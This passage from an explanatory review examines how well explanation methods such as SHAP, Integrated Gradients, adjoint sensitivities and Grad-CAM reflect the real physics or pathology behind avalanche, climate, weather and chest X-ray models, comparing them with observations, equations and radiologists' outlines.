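But it was not a true prediction, because Pérez-Guillén and colleagues had already noticed in 2022, before anyone calculated SHAP scores for the model, that it sometimes did worse when persistent weak layers were the main problem. The two correlations also amount to roughly one finding, since regions with many new-snow problems tended to have fewer persistent weak layers. Those regions may also differ in other ways. The 2022 study considered whether the bulletins were less reliable in the east, where the model did worst. Observers agreed with the bulletin less than average around Davos (71%) but more than average around St. Moritz (82%), so unreliable bulletins could not explain the whole pattern.

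A fall in agreement does not show whether the model or the forecasters were wrong. Pascal Haegeli, the editor who handled the 2025 paper, suggested that forecasters may keep warning about persistent weak layers for too long. Bulletins have rated the danger too high before. On 7 February 2019, the bulletin gave level 3 for most regions, while the model mostly predicted level 2. Of the 27 observers who reported that day, 15 chose level 2 and only 8 chose level 3. SHAP helped identify where the model and the forecasters would disagree, but evidence from the snow is needed to determine which was right.

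### March 2021 at Weissfluhjoch

Pérez-Guillén and colleagues followed the SHAP scores at Weissfluhjoch through one month that included both a storm and a persistent weak layer.

| Dates in March | Bulletin | Model and SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | Level 1 | Low snowfall totals strongly favoured level 1 |
| 15 to 17 | Rose to level 4 on the 16th | New snow raised the probability of level 4, which was near zero for the rest of the month |
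| 23 to 26 | Lower part of level 3, because of a persistent weak layer | Expected danger value fell from 2.3 to 2.0 |
| End of the month | Level 2 | Low snowfall totals again favoured level 1 |

The storm exposed a fault in the inputs. For 16 March, the model's three-day total of new snow was 59 centimetres. But its daily figures for 14, 15 and 16 March added up to only 40. Each daily figure was a weather model's forecast for the next 24 hours, whereas the three-day total combined one such forecast with station data for the time already past:

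| Input | 14 March | 15 March | 16 March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day total | Station data | Station data | Forecast | 59 cm |
| Sum of daily figures | Forecast | Forecast | Forecast | 40 cm |

Both rows include the forecast for 16 March, so the missing 19 centimetres must come from the first two days, when the weather model predicted too little snow. An error in the forecast for the 16th would not show up in the comparison, because it would affect both totals equally.

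The shortfall mattered because low daily snowfall reduced the predicted probability of level 4. A second version of the model, using measurements from the previous 24 hours, came closer to level 4 during the storm. The researchers found the error from the input values, which their chart printed beside the SHAP scores. A plain table of inputs would also have revealed it, but the scores helped to show how it distorted the prediction. Wrong river distances had caused a similar problem at Christchurch.

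From 23 to 26 March, it was less clear that the inputs were causing the disagreement. The gap between the model's prediction and the bulletin's rating, which corresponds to about 2.67 on the model's scale, grew from roughly 0.4 to 0.7. The critical cut length was still short, which indicated unstable snow, but with little fresh snow this was not enough to keep the prediction high.

The low weight may have been justified, because the natural stability index stayed low throughout March while the bulletin's danger level ranged from 1 to 4. An input that barely changes cannot help a model distinguish safe days from dangerous ones. The low SHAP scores therefore reflect these simulated measures, not real slopes. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues recommend adding better measures of stability. If agreement then improved mainly where weak layers are common, that would support their diagnosis.

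### Forecasters on both sides of the comparison

The model learned from danger levels that forecasters had published over more than 20 years. Forecasters raise the level after heavy snowfall, so the model learns to do the same, and new snow appears as important in the SHAP explanation. When forecasters recognise their own reasoning in that explanation, their approval may show only that the model copied them. If they shared a mistaken habit, a model that copied them well would reproduce it, and its explanation would still look right to them. Checking a landslide model against the inventory used to train it has the same weakness.

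Pérez-Guillén and colleagues reduced the problem by training this version of the model on about a tenth of the available cases, which they had checked against other evidence. For levels 1 to 3, that evidence was mostly the ratings of observers in the field. Observers see the actual conditions, but they use the same definitions and guidelines as forecasters, so a habit shared by both groups could go undetected.

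Level 4 had a firmer basis in recorded avalanches. A day qualified if it had at least five avalanches of size 2 or larger, including one of size 3 or larger, and a high enough combined activity score. Even so, the researchers discarded qualifying days if the bulletin had given level 1 or 2, which were the days when the forecast was most clearly at odds with the recorded avalanches.

Another filter directly affects the main SHAP finding. Before training, the researchers removed level-4 cases with less than 30 centimetres of new snow in three days, because they considered them unlikely. The model therefore saw no level-4 cases below that amount, and the filter itself created part of the link between new snow and level 4. At Weissfluhjoch, the SHAP score for three-day snowfall began to favour level 4 at about 30 centimetres. The match with the filter may be a coincidence, since the figure comes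 from one station in one month, but the figure shouldn't be taken as evidence of a natural threshold.

The 2025 study suggests using SHAP charts to teach new forecasters which inputs and thresholds matter. This could be a good way to pass on established practice, but it would also pass on any errors in it, with the added authority of a computer model.

Forecasters take weak layers seriously, so the model's disagreement with them over these layers cannot easily be explained by the model copying them. The disagreement is therefore more informative about the model than the agreement on new snow.

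### Evidence from avalanches

Observed avalanches and stability tests on real snow can provide independent evidence, provided that nobody used them to set the training labels. In *Integrating automated avalanche detections for validating and explaining avalanche forecasting models*, Pérez-Guillén, Simeon and colleagues compared the model with 24 natural dry-snow avalanches at Vallée de la Sionne in the winter of 2020 to 2021. The avalanches were recorded by seismic sensors, which work in any weather. The expected danger value averaged 3.2 in 24-hour periods with an avalanche and 1.9 in those without, and it was higher for larger avalanches. These results independently support the predictions, but they come from one site, in a region where the model already agreed well with the bulletin.

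The same paper applied SHAP to a very large powder-snow avalanche on 28 January 2021. The model gave level 4 a probability of 0.77, mainly because of 34.2 centimetres of new snow in a day and 70.2 centimetres in three days. The seven-day total, also 70.2 centimetres, raised the probability too, although it measured the same snowfall. The avalanche shows that the high danger rating was reasonable, but not that the explanation was correct, because a weak layer beneath the new snow could have been decisive. Testing that would require examining the layer that failed. The weather station was also 2 kilometres away and lower than the slope where the avalanche began.

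Snowfall thresholds offer a rough check on the explanations. Mayer and colleagues, cited in the 2025 study, found from observed avalanches that natural releases became likely at about 22 centimetres of new snow in one day or 53 in three. In the Weissfluhjoch explanations, new snow began to raise the predicted probability of level 4 at about 17 centimetres in one day and 30 in three. These lower figures are not necessarily wrong, because a SHAP score turns positive as soon as an input raises the probability above its average, which can happen long before level 4 becomes the most likely outcome.

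Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, covering the three winters from 2022 to 2025, in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* They compared forecasts for the places and days of 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches with forecasts for a broad sample of mountain terrain. Relative to that sample, natural avalanches were about 1,160 times as frequent in the model's highest danger category as in its lowest. For the human forecasts, the figure was about 1,200 to 1,270.

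The forecasters' small lead is hard to interpret because they could see the model's output, as well as reports of recent avalanches that the model did not have. The study also pooled avalanches from new snow with those from persistent weak layers, so it does not show who was right at Weissfluhjoch in late March. Splitting the records by the layer that failed would help settle this. Researchers could then check whether SHAP gave stability more weight before the weak-layer avalanches.

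None of these studies had forecasters judge the explanations in a controlled way. Forecasters who used the model from the winter of 2021–22 onwards generally found its predictions useful and plausible, but that opinion is about the predictions, not the explanations. Karsten Müller, another reviewer of the 2025 paper, thought explanations could help forecasters compare the model's analysis with their own and notice factors they had overlooked. Techel already uses disagreements over predictions in this way. He told PowderGuide that when the model's prediction differs from his, he considers whether he or the model has missed something.

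Consulting the model is sensible, but it makes later bulletins less useful as a reference for checking the model. By the winter of 2023 to 2024, forecasters were including the model in their discussions when they set danger levels, according to a press text published by idw. A forecaster who changes a rating after seeing the model's output raises the agreement between them, whether or not the change was right. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues left out all winters after 2020 to 2021 for this reason.

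## Climate and weather: explanations compared with known physics

In climate and weather science, unlike in avalanche forecasting, researchers can sometimes calculate what an explanation should look like without asking an expert. They invent a climate whose rules they know, or use physical equations to work out how a forecast should respond to each input.

### An artificial climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, took the first approach. They generated a million maps of the sea surface, each showing how much warmer or cooler than normal the water was at 458 points. Neighbouring points tended to be warm or cool together, as they are in real observations. A formula then turned each map into one number, which stood for the climate of some region:

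$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

Each function $C_i$ depends only on the temperature at point $i$. Its graph consists of straight segments with different slopes, and it equals zero when the water is at its normal temperature. Because the response is the sum of these functions, the true contribution of point $i$, compared with a baseline of normal temperatures everywhere, is $C_i(x_i)$.

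Two invented points show how explanation methods can go wrong on such a formula. At point A, the water is 1 degree cooler than normal and the response falls by 2 for every degree of warming, so the point contributes +2. At point B, the water is 2 degrees warmer than normal and the response rises by 3 over the first degree of warming, then falls by 1 per degree, so the point also contributes +2.

| | Point A | Point B |
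|---|---|---|
| True contribution | +2 | +2 |
| Gradient saliency | −2 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient | +2 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients | +2 | +2 |
| Occlusion (reset one point to normal) | +2 | +2 |

Saliency has the wrong sign at both points because it measures the effect of a little more warming, not what the present temperature has contributed.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network explained just over 99% of the variation in the response. They then compared each explanation method's scores with the true contributions. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) each had an average correlation of about 0.8. These four methods share much of their arithmetic, so their results are not independent successes. Saliency and SmoothGrad had an average correlation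 of almost zero.

The α1β0 rule, a popular variant of LRP, passes only positive signals back through the network, so every score takes the sign of the prediction. In one example with a positive prediction, the Atlantic had lowered the response, but the rule gave the whole ocean positive scores. A scientist reading that map would have concluded that the Atlantic had raised the response.

Even the best methods reached only 0.8. Integrated Gradients and occlusion would both recover every contribution exactly if applied to the formula itself, so the shortfall must come from the network, which had learned a somewhat different formula that gave nearly the same predictions. This probably happened because neighbouring points warm and cool together, so the network can assign one point's effect to another with little loss of accuracy.

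Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model, so its scores accurately described the study's linear regression. But their average correlation with the true contributions in the climate was only about 0.55, because the regression explained just 65% of the variation.

Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial climate, a sum of separate effects, may not represent more complex physical problems. In the real climate, the effect of a warm Pacific can depend on the state of other oceans. With a shared baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must agree on a sum, but they differed on the force of wind on a wall, where speed and area interact. The artificial climate therefore does not test how well a method handles interactions, which is where the two methods differ.

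A later benchmark, from *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), used pictures containing circular and square frames. An image network had to decide which shape covered more area, and it was right more than 99% of the time. In the reference explanation, pixels in circular frames count towards "circles" and pixels in square frames count against it. Some methods again failed to separate positive from negative contributions. This reference is less secure than the sum used in the earlier benchmark, because it assumes that the network adds up pixels. A network could instead estimate each frame's size from its outer edge, and a faithful explanation would then fail the test.

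### One prediction, four baselines

The contributions in the artificial climate are true only relative to a baseline of normal temperatures. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, examined how much the choice of baseline matters. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. Their network received a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predicted that year's global temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that occurs at different times in different simulations. It leaves the changes caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences.

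For one map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this figure against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
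| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Each map is a defensible answer to a different question. The first is about why the planet is not at freezing point, the second about why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, and the third about why 2022 was slightly cooler than 2025. Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so running both would not have revealed how much the maps depended on the baseline.

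A small linear model shows why the maps differ. Suppose the predicted temperature rises by 0.1°C for each degree of warming at either of two places. Since pre-industrial times, the tropical place has warmed from 26°C to 27°C and the mountain place from −8°C to −5°C. If the baseline is 0°C, the tropical place contributes +2.7°C to the prediction and the mountain place −0.5°C, so the tropics dominate. The mountains matter more when the baseline is the pre-industrial temperature at each place, because the contributions are then +0.1°C for the tropics and +0.3°C for the mountains.

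Zero is also an arbitrary baseline for temperature. In kelvin, the same two places are at about 300 and 268, and Input×Gradient, which always measures from zero, would score them 30.0 and 26.8. The change of units alone would nearly erase the relative difference between their scores.

Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the first map as a sign that the network has learned how heat in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0°C. The map is weak evidence for this, since a model that only averaged all the temperatures would also give high scores to the tropics, the warmest places. The training data also included no planet at 0°C everywhere, so part of the calculation behind the map depends on how the network behaves far outside that data.

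The comparison with 2025 is a better check against physics. That simulated year had a strong El Niño–type pattern in the tropical Pacific, so the region differed greatly from 2022. The network gave the region little weight, whereas a model that merely averaged the map would have scored it highly. Climate scientists regard El Niño as a natural fluctuation, which the network had to ignore to do its task well. The Arctic also had low scores in the comparison with 1850–1880, despite strong warming there. Mamalakis and colleagues hypothesize that large natural swings make the Arctic a poor indicator of the global trend.

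### The Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues replaced the artificial sum with equations in which the variables interact. In 1963, Edward Lorenz reduced the motion of a heated fluid to three changing quantities:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Roughly, $x$ describes how fast the fluid turns over, while $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences within it. Plotted together over time, the three quantities trace a shape like a butterfly. The system circles within one wing for a while, then crosses to the other. Two similar states within a wing usually stay similar for some time, but near the crossing a tiny difference can determine which wing the system enters next.

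Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the three values a quarter of a time unit ahead from their current values. The network explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data. They then calculated, from the equations alone, how a slight change in each input alters each output, which gave nine true slopes for every state. To get reference attributions as well, they replaced the network's slopes with the true slopes in the formulas for Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

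| What the method measures | Methods compared | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small changes | Gradient saliency | True slopes |
| Contribution from a baseline built into the method | Input×Gradient, three versions of LRP | True slopes multiplied by the current state |
| Contribution from a baseline the user chooses | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | True slopes averaged along the path from the baseline |

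Ignoring signs, and excluding the α1β0 version of LRP, the methods' scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with their matching references. With mismatched references, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33. Saliency did well when compared with true slopes, which suggests that its near-zero result on the artificial climate reflected a mismatched reference. In that test, Mamalakis and colleagues had compared a sensitivity with a table of contributions, and had said that the two are different things.

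The choice of agreement measure also matters. The share of scores with the correct sign was 0.90 to 1.00 for matching references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones, so a researcher who checked only signs could easily accept an explanation that measured the wrong quantity.

The same method can measure different things depending on how it is set up. When Higgs and colleagues had SHAP fill in unknown inputs with the average state, its results resembled those of Integrated Gradients. When they used real states close to the current one, the pattern of importance looked more like that of saliency. With nearby states, SHAP measures the effect of small changes from the current state, which is close to what saliency measures with a slope.

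#### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

The network's forecasts tended to be best within the wings, but its explanations agreed least with the physical references there. The explanations agreed more closely at the crossing, where the forecasts were worse.

Suppose, for example, that the starting value of an input varies by 0.1 from case to case. If the true slope within a wing is 0.2 and the network has learned 0.4, its forecast is wrong by 0.02. If the true slope at the crossing is 5 and the network has again learned double, 10, its forecast is wrong by 0.5. Training penalises the square of the error, which is 625 times larger at the crossing, so it strongly corrects the slopes there but hardly corrects those within a wing.

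Higgs and colleagues tested this pattern by measuring how unevenly the true equations stretch small differences at each state. For six of the seven methods, explanations tended to have smaller errors where stretching was more uneven, as is typical at the crossing (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast errors tended to be slightly larger where stretching was more uneven (correlation of 0.23), so the network was not better at everything near the crossing.

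Agreement within the wings can be poor even when the errors are small, because the measure compares the pattern of the nine slopes and ignores their overall size. When the true slopes are small, a small error can change the pattern a lot. Such errors are tolerable for someone who only wants a forecast, but not for someone using the explanation to learn which variable drives the fluid.

The crossing also causes problems when explanation methods are ranked without a physical reference. In their 2024 guide to ranking explanation methods in climate science, Bommer and colleagues consider robustness, which means that a small change in the input should change the explanation only a little. Higgs and colleagues object that some systems respond abruptly. Near the crossing, a correct explanation may have to change quickly, and a ranking that rewards robustness would favour an explanation that wrongly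 stays the same.

### Tracing a forecast back to its starting conditions

A real weather model has millions of variables, so nobody can calculate its slopes by changing each one in turn. Meteorologists instead use an adjoint, a companion program that starts from one feature of a forecast, such as tomorrow's wind over a city, and works backwards to find how sensitive that feature is to every starting value. According to *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, this sensitivity analysis is the main use of adjoints, and all their other uses derive from it.

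For small changes, a weather model behaves like a table of multipliers, $M$, which turns changes in the starting state into changes in the forecast. If $J$ is the feature of interest, the adjoint swaps the rows and columns of the table and applies it in reverse:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{\text{start}}} = M^{T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{\text{forecast}}}$$

In an invented region with a western and an eastern town, the weather moves from west to east. Tomorrow's eastern wind changes by 0.3 times any change in today's eastern wind and by 0.9 times any change in today's western wind. These multipliers are its one-day sensitivities. Tomorrow's western wind depends only on today's western wind, with a sensitivity of 0.6.

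Going back another day means applying the multipliers again. The sensitivity to the east becomes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the sensitivity to the west becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81. The sensitivity moves further upwind as the calculation goes further back. Meteorologists look for this movement when they judge whether a network's sensitivities make physical sense.

Gradient saliency in a neural network is the same calculation as adjoint sensitivity in a physical model. Standard software does it automatically for the network, but a physical model needs a specially written adjoint. *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) describes writing one as tedious and expensive, partly because programmers must decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. For that reason, few studies have compared network and adjoint sensitivities,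 and two that did reached quite different results.

### Cyclone Xynthia

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. A study of the storm used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based weather model, to find which starting conditions most affected the energy of the winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues later repeated the calculation with SFNO, a neural network trained on past weather, in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025).

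Both sets of maps highlighted the same filament of moist air, about 40 kilometres wide, running from west of the Azores towards Portugal. They also showed similar patterns for temperature and north–south wind, including an S-shaped band off the Portuguese coast. When the forecast period increased from 24 to 48 hours, the network's sensitivities shifted west, against the prevailing wind, as expected.

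Baño-Medina and colleagues then used the sensitivities to alter the starting conditions, with changes no larger than typical measurement errors. The altered forecast had stronger winds, and reversing the changes weakened the winds by a similar amount. Moving the changes 20 degrees west, where the sensitivity was low, had almost no effect. These experiments show that the sensitivities accurately describe how the network behaves. The evidence that they are also physically right is their resemblance to the COAMPS maps.

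Baño-Medina and colleagues judged that resemblance by eye and call the comparison "purely qualitative", because the two models had different starting data, variables and grids. The network also showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which they knew of no physical reason. It depended heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure levels, and this partly masked the influence of the other variables. COAMPS derives geopotential from other variables, so its adjoint gives no geopotential map to compare with the network's strongest sensitivities. The close match therefore covers only part of what the network used, for a single storm.

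### A point in the jet stream

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024; journal version 2026), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, obtained much worse results with GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind. They calculated how sensitive the temperature at a single point in the jet stream was to conditions six hours earlier, and compared the results with those from the adjoint of MPAS-A, another physics-based model.

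In the adjoint of the physical model, MPAS-A, temperature depended on conditions upwind. In GraphCast, the only earlier temperature that affected the forecast temperature was the one at the same point six hours before. This makes little physical sense, because a jet stream blowing at 50 metres a second carries air more than 1,000 kilometres in six hours. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind did extend upwind in a realistic pattern, although with more noise than in MPAS-A. Its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's.

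An error in calculating the sensitivities could have caused the strange behaviour, so Tian and colleagues checked the calculation in two ways. They made small changes to GraphCast's inputs and confirmed that the forecast changed as the sensitivities predicted. They also calculated one quantity both forwards and backwards through the network, and the two results agreed to 15 digits. The explanation was therefore faithful to GraphCast, and the strange behaviour came from the model itself.

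However, the reference is incomplete, because the MPAS-A adjoint covers the large-scale flow of air but not processes too small for its grid, such as convection and radiation. GraphCast learned from data that include the effects of those processes, and humidity affects temperature largely through them. Some of the tenfold difference in humidity may therefore come from their absence in the adjoint. Their absence is much less likely to explain the temperature result, because the jet stream should carry air away from the point with or without clouds.

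Even a complete adjoint can differ from the physical model it comes from. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), which describes adjoint software for oceans and the atmosphere, lists three reasons: the adjoint treats every response as linear, it may be inexact, and it may be incorrect. Researchers can detect the first problem by making equal and opposite changes to the starting state. If the responses are also roughly equal and opposite, as they were in the Xynthia experiment, the linear approximation is fair.

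Other work also suggests that some weather networks respond to small changes in unphysical ways. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the networks they tested reproduced the butterfly effect (the rapid growth of tiny disturbances) in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated growth, and in others it came only from numerical noise.

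GraphCast's sensitivities can still be useful. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used them to adjust the starting conditions of GraphCast forecasts throughout 2020, which reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. The adjusted conditions could be closer to the true atmosphere, or they could compensate for GraphCast's own faults. The improvement would be evidence of realistic physics to the extent that the same adjustments also improved forecasts from an unrelated model.

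These studies do not establish that SFNO learned the physics and GraphCast did not, because their setups differed. The Xynthia study averaged the wind energy over a bay, and averaging tends to cancel noise that remains when the target is a single point. The forecast periods, physical models and weather also differed. Testing both networks on the same target with the same adjoint would show how much of the difference in results comes from the networks.

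### Four networks and a matched adjoint

In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by working with a simpler fluid. They simulated two-dimensional convection, the process from which Lorenz derived his equations, and trained four kinds of network on the same simulations. Their reference was an adjoint of the simulation, so it described the same physics as the networks, with the same variables.

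All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. Chen and colleagues then calculated how the average temperature in a small region, 20 steps ahead, depended on the starting state. They compared the networks with the adjoint using pattern similarity and relative error. Pattern similarity is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, regardless of overall strength. Relative error also depends on strength.

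| Network | Forecast accuracy (rank) | Pattern similarity to adjoint | Relative error of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | Nearly 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | Nearly 2 |

Three of the four networks had an average relative error above 1, the error that a map with no sensitivity anywhere would have. The Swin Transformer's forecasts were the second most accurate, but its sensitivities were no closer to the physics than those of the network with the least accurate forecasts. It had scattered patches of positive and negative sensitivity upstream, where the adjoint had a continuous positive band.

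Chen and colleagues also traced the error to the networks. They made a range of small changes to the starting state and ran both the simulation and the networks. Each network's sensitivities closely predicted how that network would respond, so the explanations were faithful. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well for all but the largest changes, so it was a sound reference. The networks had therefore learned to make good forecasts with the wrong dependence on the starting state. This matters because forecasters often run a model from many slightly different starting states to estimate how uncertain a forecast is, and a network with the wrong sensitivities will give those forecasts the wrong spread.

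A simulated two-dimensional fluid is far simpler than the atmosphere, so the ranking of the four networks may not carry over to weather models. SFNO, which did well on Xynthia, belongs to the same broad family of designs as FNO and AFNO, which did badly here.

Most climate predictions have no matched adjoint, so Chen and colleagues looked for three kinds of indirect evidence in a network that predicts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. The network's sensitivities were similar across El Niño events, predicted how it responded to larger changes, and agreed with the known precursors of El Niño. The first check would miss any mistake that the network makes in every event. The second would not have revealed the problem with the Swin Transformer, whose sensitivities also predicted its own responses. Only the third uses evidence from outside the network, and it relies on what scientists already expect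 to see.

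## Chest X-rays: heatmaps measured against radiologists' outlines

Because no equation gives the correct heatmap for a chest X-ray, researchers can check heatmaps against radiologists' markings of the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven explanation methods with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays, and their agreement with the first two served as a human ceiling for the heatmaps' scores. Without that ceiling, a poor score could mean either a poor heatmap or a disease that is hard to locate.

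### How the benchmark worked

The study's neural networks were trained on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Its labels record which findings an image shows but not where they are. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, two variants of it (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Each produced a heatmap for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung.

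The test set had 668 X-rays from 500 patients. The two reference radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding. The other three drew their own outlines and marked the single point that best represented each finding. All five knew which findings each image showed and only had to locate them. Stanford AIMI has made the outlines public in its *CheXlocalize* dataset, which now includes the work of both groups.

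For each finding, Saporta and colleagues scored heatmaps only on images that showed the finding, so that the network's false positives would not count against the explanation method. They also averaged the heatmaps from several trained copies of a network. For most findings, the averaged heatmaps matched the radiologists' outlines better than heatmaps from a single copy did.

### Three scores for one heatmap

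The grid below represents an invented X-ray divided into 20 cells. Each number is a cell's heatmap score, and the six cells in bold are inside a radiologist's outline.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **1** | **2** | **6** | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | **0** | **1** | **4** | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap, or intersection over union, compares two regions. The heatmap first needs a cut-off, which turns it into a region $H$ of highlighted cells. If $R$ is the region inside the outline,

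$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}$$

With a cut-off of 3, the heatmap highlights four cells, two of them inside the outline. The highlighted area and the outline together cover eight cells, so the overlap is 2/8 = 0.25. Lowering the cut-off to 1 highlights seven cells, five of them inside, and raises the overlap to 5/8 = 0.63. Saporta and colleagues used a standard rule to pick the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Tuning the cut-off for each finding made no significant difference to their comparison with radiologists.

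Suppose a second radiologist left column B out of her outline. Her overlap with the first radiologist would be 4/6 = 0.67, which is the benchmark for the heatmap's 0.25. In the real data, the radiologists' average overlap was highest for the enlarged heart, at 0.72.

The pointing game uses only the heatmap's brightest cell. Here it is D2, which is inside the outline, so the heatmap scores a hit. The hit rate is the share of images with a hit. To score the radiologists, Saporta and colleagues used the point each had marked as most representative.

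A third measure is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the outline. If $a_i$ is the score of cell $i$,

$$\text{Share inside} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The grid's scores add up to 20, of which 14 are inside, so the share is 0.70. A heatmap with the same score everywhere would get 6/20 = 0.30, so a given share is more impressive for a small finding than for a large one. The choice of region matters too. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) had no outlines and measured the share inside a rough lung area. A heatmap could score perfectly on that measure while highlighting the healthy lung.

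### Grad-CAM and the radiologists

Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower (about 57% against 81%).

*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reprints the hit rates for nine of the findings and adds the rate expected from picking a cell at random on an 8-by-8 grid.

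| Finding | Images | Random cell | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | 10 | 7.5% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 8.9% | 29.0% | 85.0% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 177 | 9.5% | 50.1% | 87.0% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) | 120 | 8.6% | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened centre of the chest) | 297 | 20.2% | 81.8% | 95.7% |
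| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 175 | 16.0% | 90.3% | 97.2% |
| Airspace opacity (white patches in the lung) | 309 | 8.6% | 49.8% | 55.9% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 83 | 18.1% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 35 | 10.4% | 73.8% | 51.0% |

The tenth finding, support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee well-placed heatmaps. The network was excellent at detecting these devices (AUC 0.969), but Grad-CAM's brightest point was on a device only 35.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the radiologists.

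The two widest gaps in the table come from very few images. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM had about 4 hits in 14 images and the radiologists about 12. The difference is real but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 35% to 92% below the radiologists' rate.

Radiologists' performance is not a strict upper limit for heatmaps. For consolidation, Grad-CAM had a higher hit rate than the radiologists, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its overlap was significantly higher for both consolidation and atelectasis. Grad-CAM probably did better on consolidation because the two groups of radiologists disagreed about where it was. When experts hit each other's outlines only half the time, those outlines are too inconsistent to be a good test of a heatmap.

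The random-cell rate is too low a baseline for the heart, which is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray. Gosai and colleagues asked GPT-4, a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, to name the grid cell where a finding was most prominent. For an enlarged heart, it consistently chose cells in the centre and scored 89.1%, close to Grad-CAM's 90.3%, although the scoring differed slightly because a cell counted as a hit if at least half of it was inside the outline. A heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the chest would probably do about as well, so Grad-CAM's score is weak evidence that it had found anything in a particular image.

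### Small findings, odd shapes and confident predictions

Saporta and colleagues examined how Grad-CAM's overlap varied with the size and shape of a finding. In their fitted lines, overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest findings to the largest, and fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated and by 0.26 from the most to the least rectangular. Each line used only one feature, so if small findings also tend to be elongated, the lines for size and elongation partly reflect the same effect.

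Some of this follows from how overlap is calculated, since shifting a region by one cell reduces the overlap only slightly for a heart but almost entirely for a small nodule. The same effect applied to the radiologists, though, and their lead over Grad-CAM was still widest for small and irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a cause, since each cell is about 143 pixels across on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also often merged separate patches of disease into one large blob.

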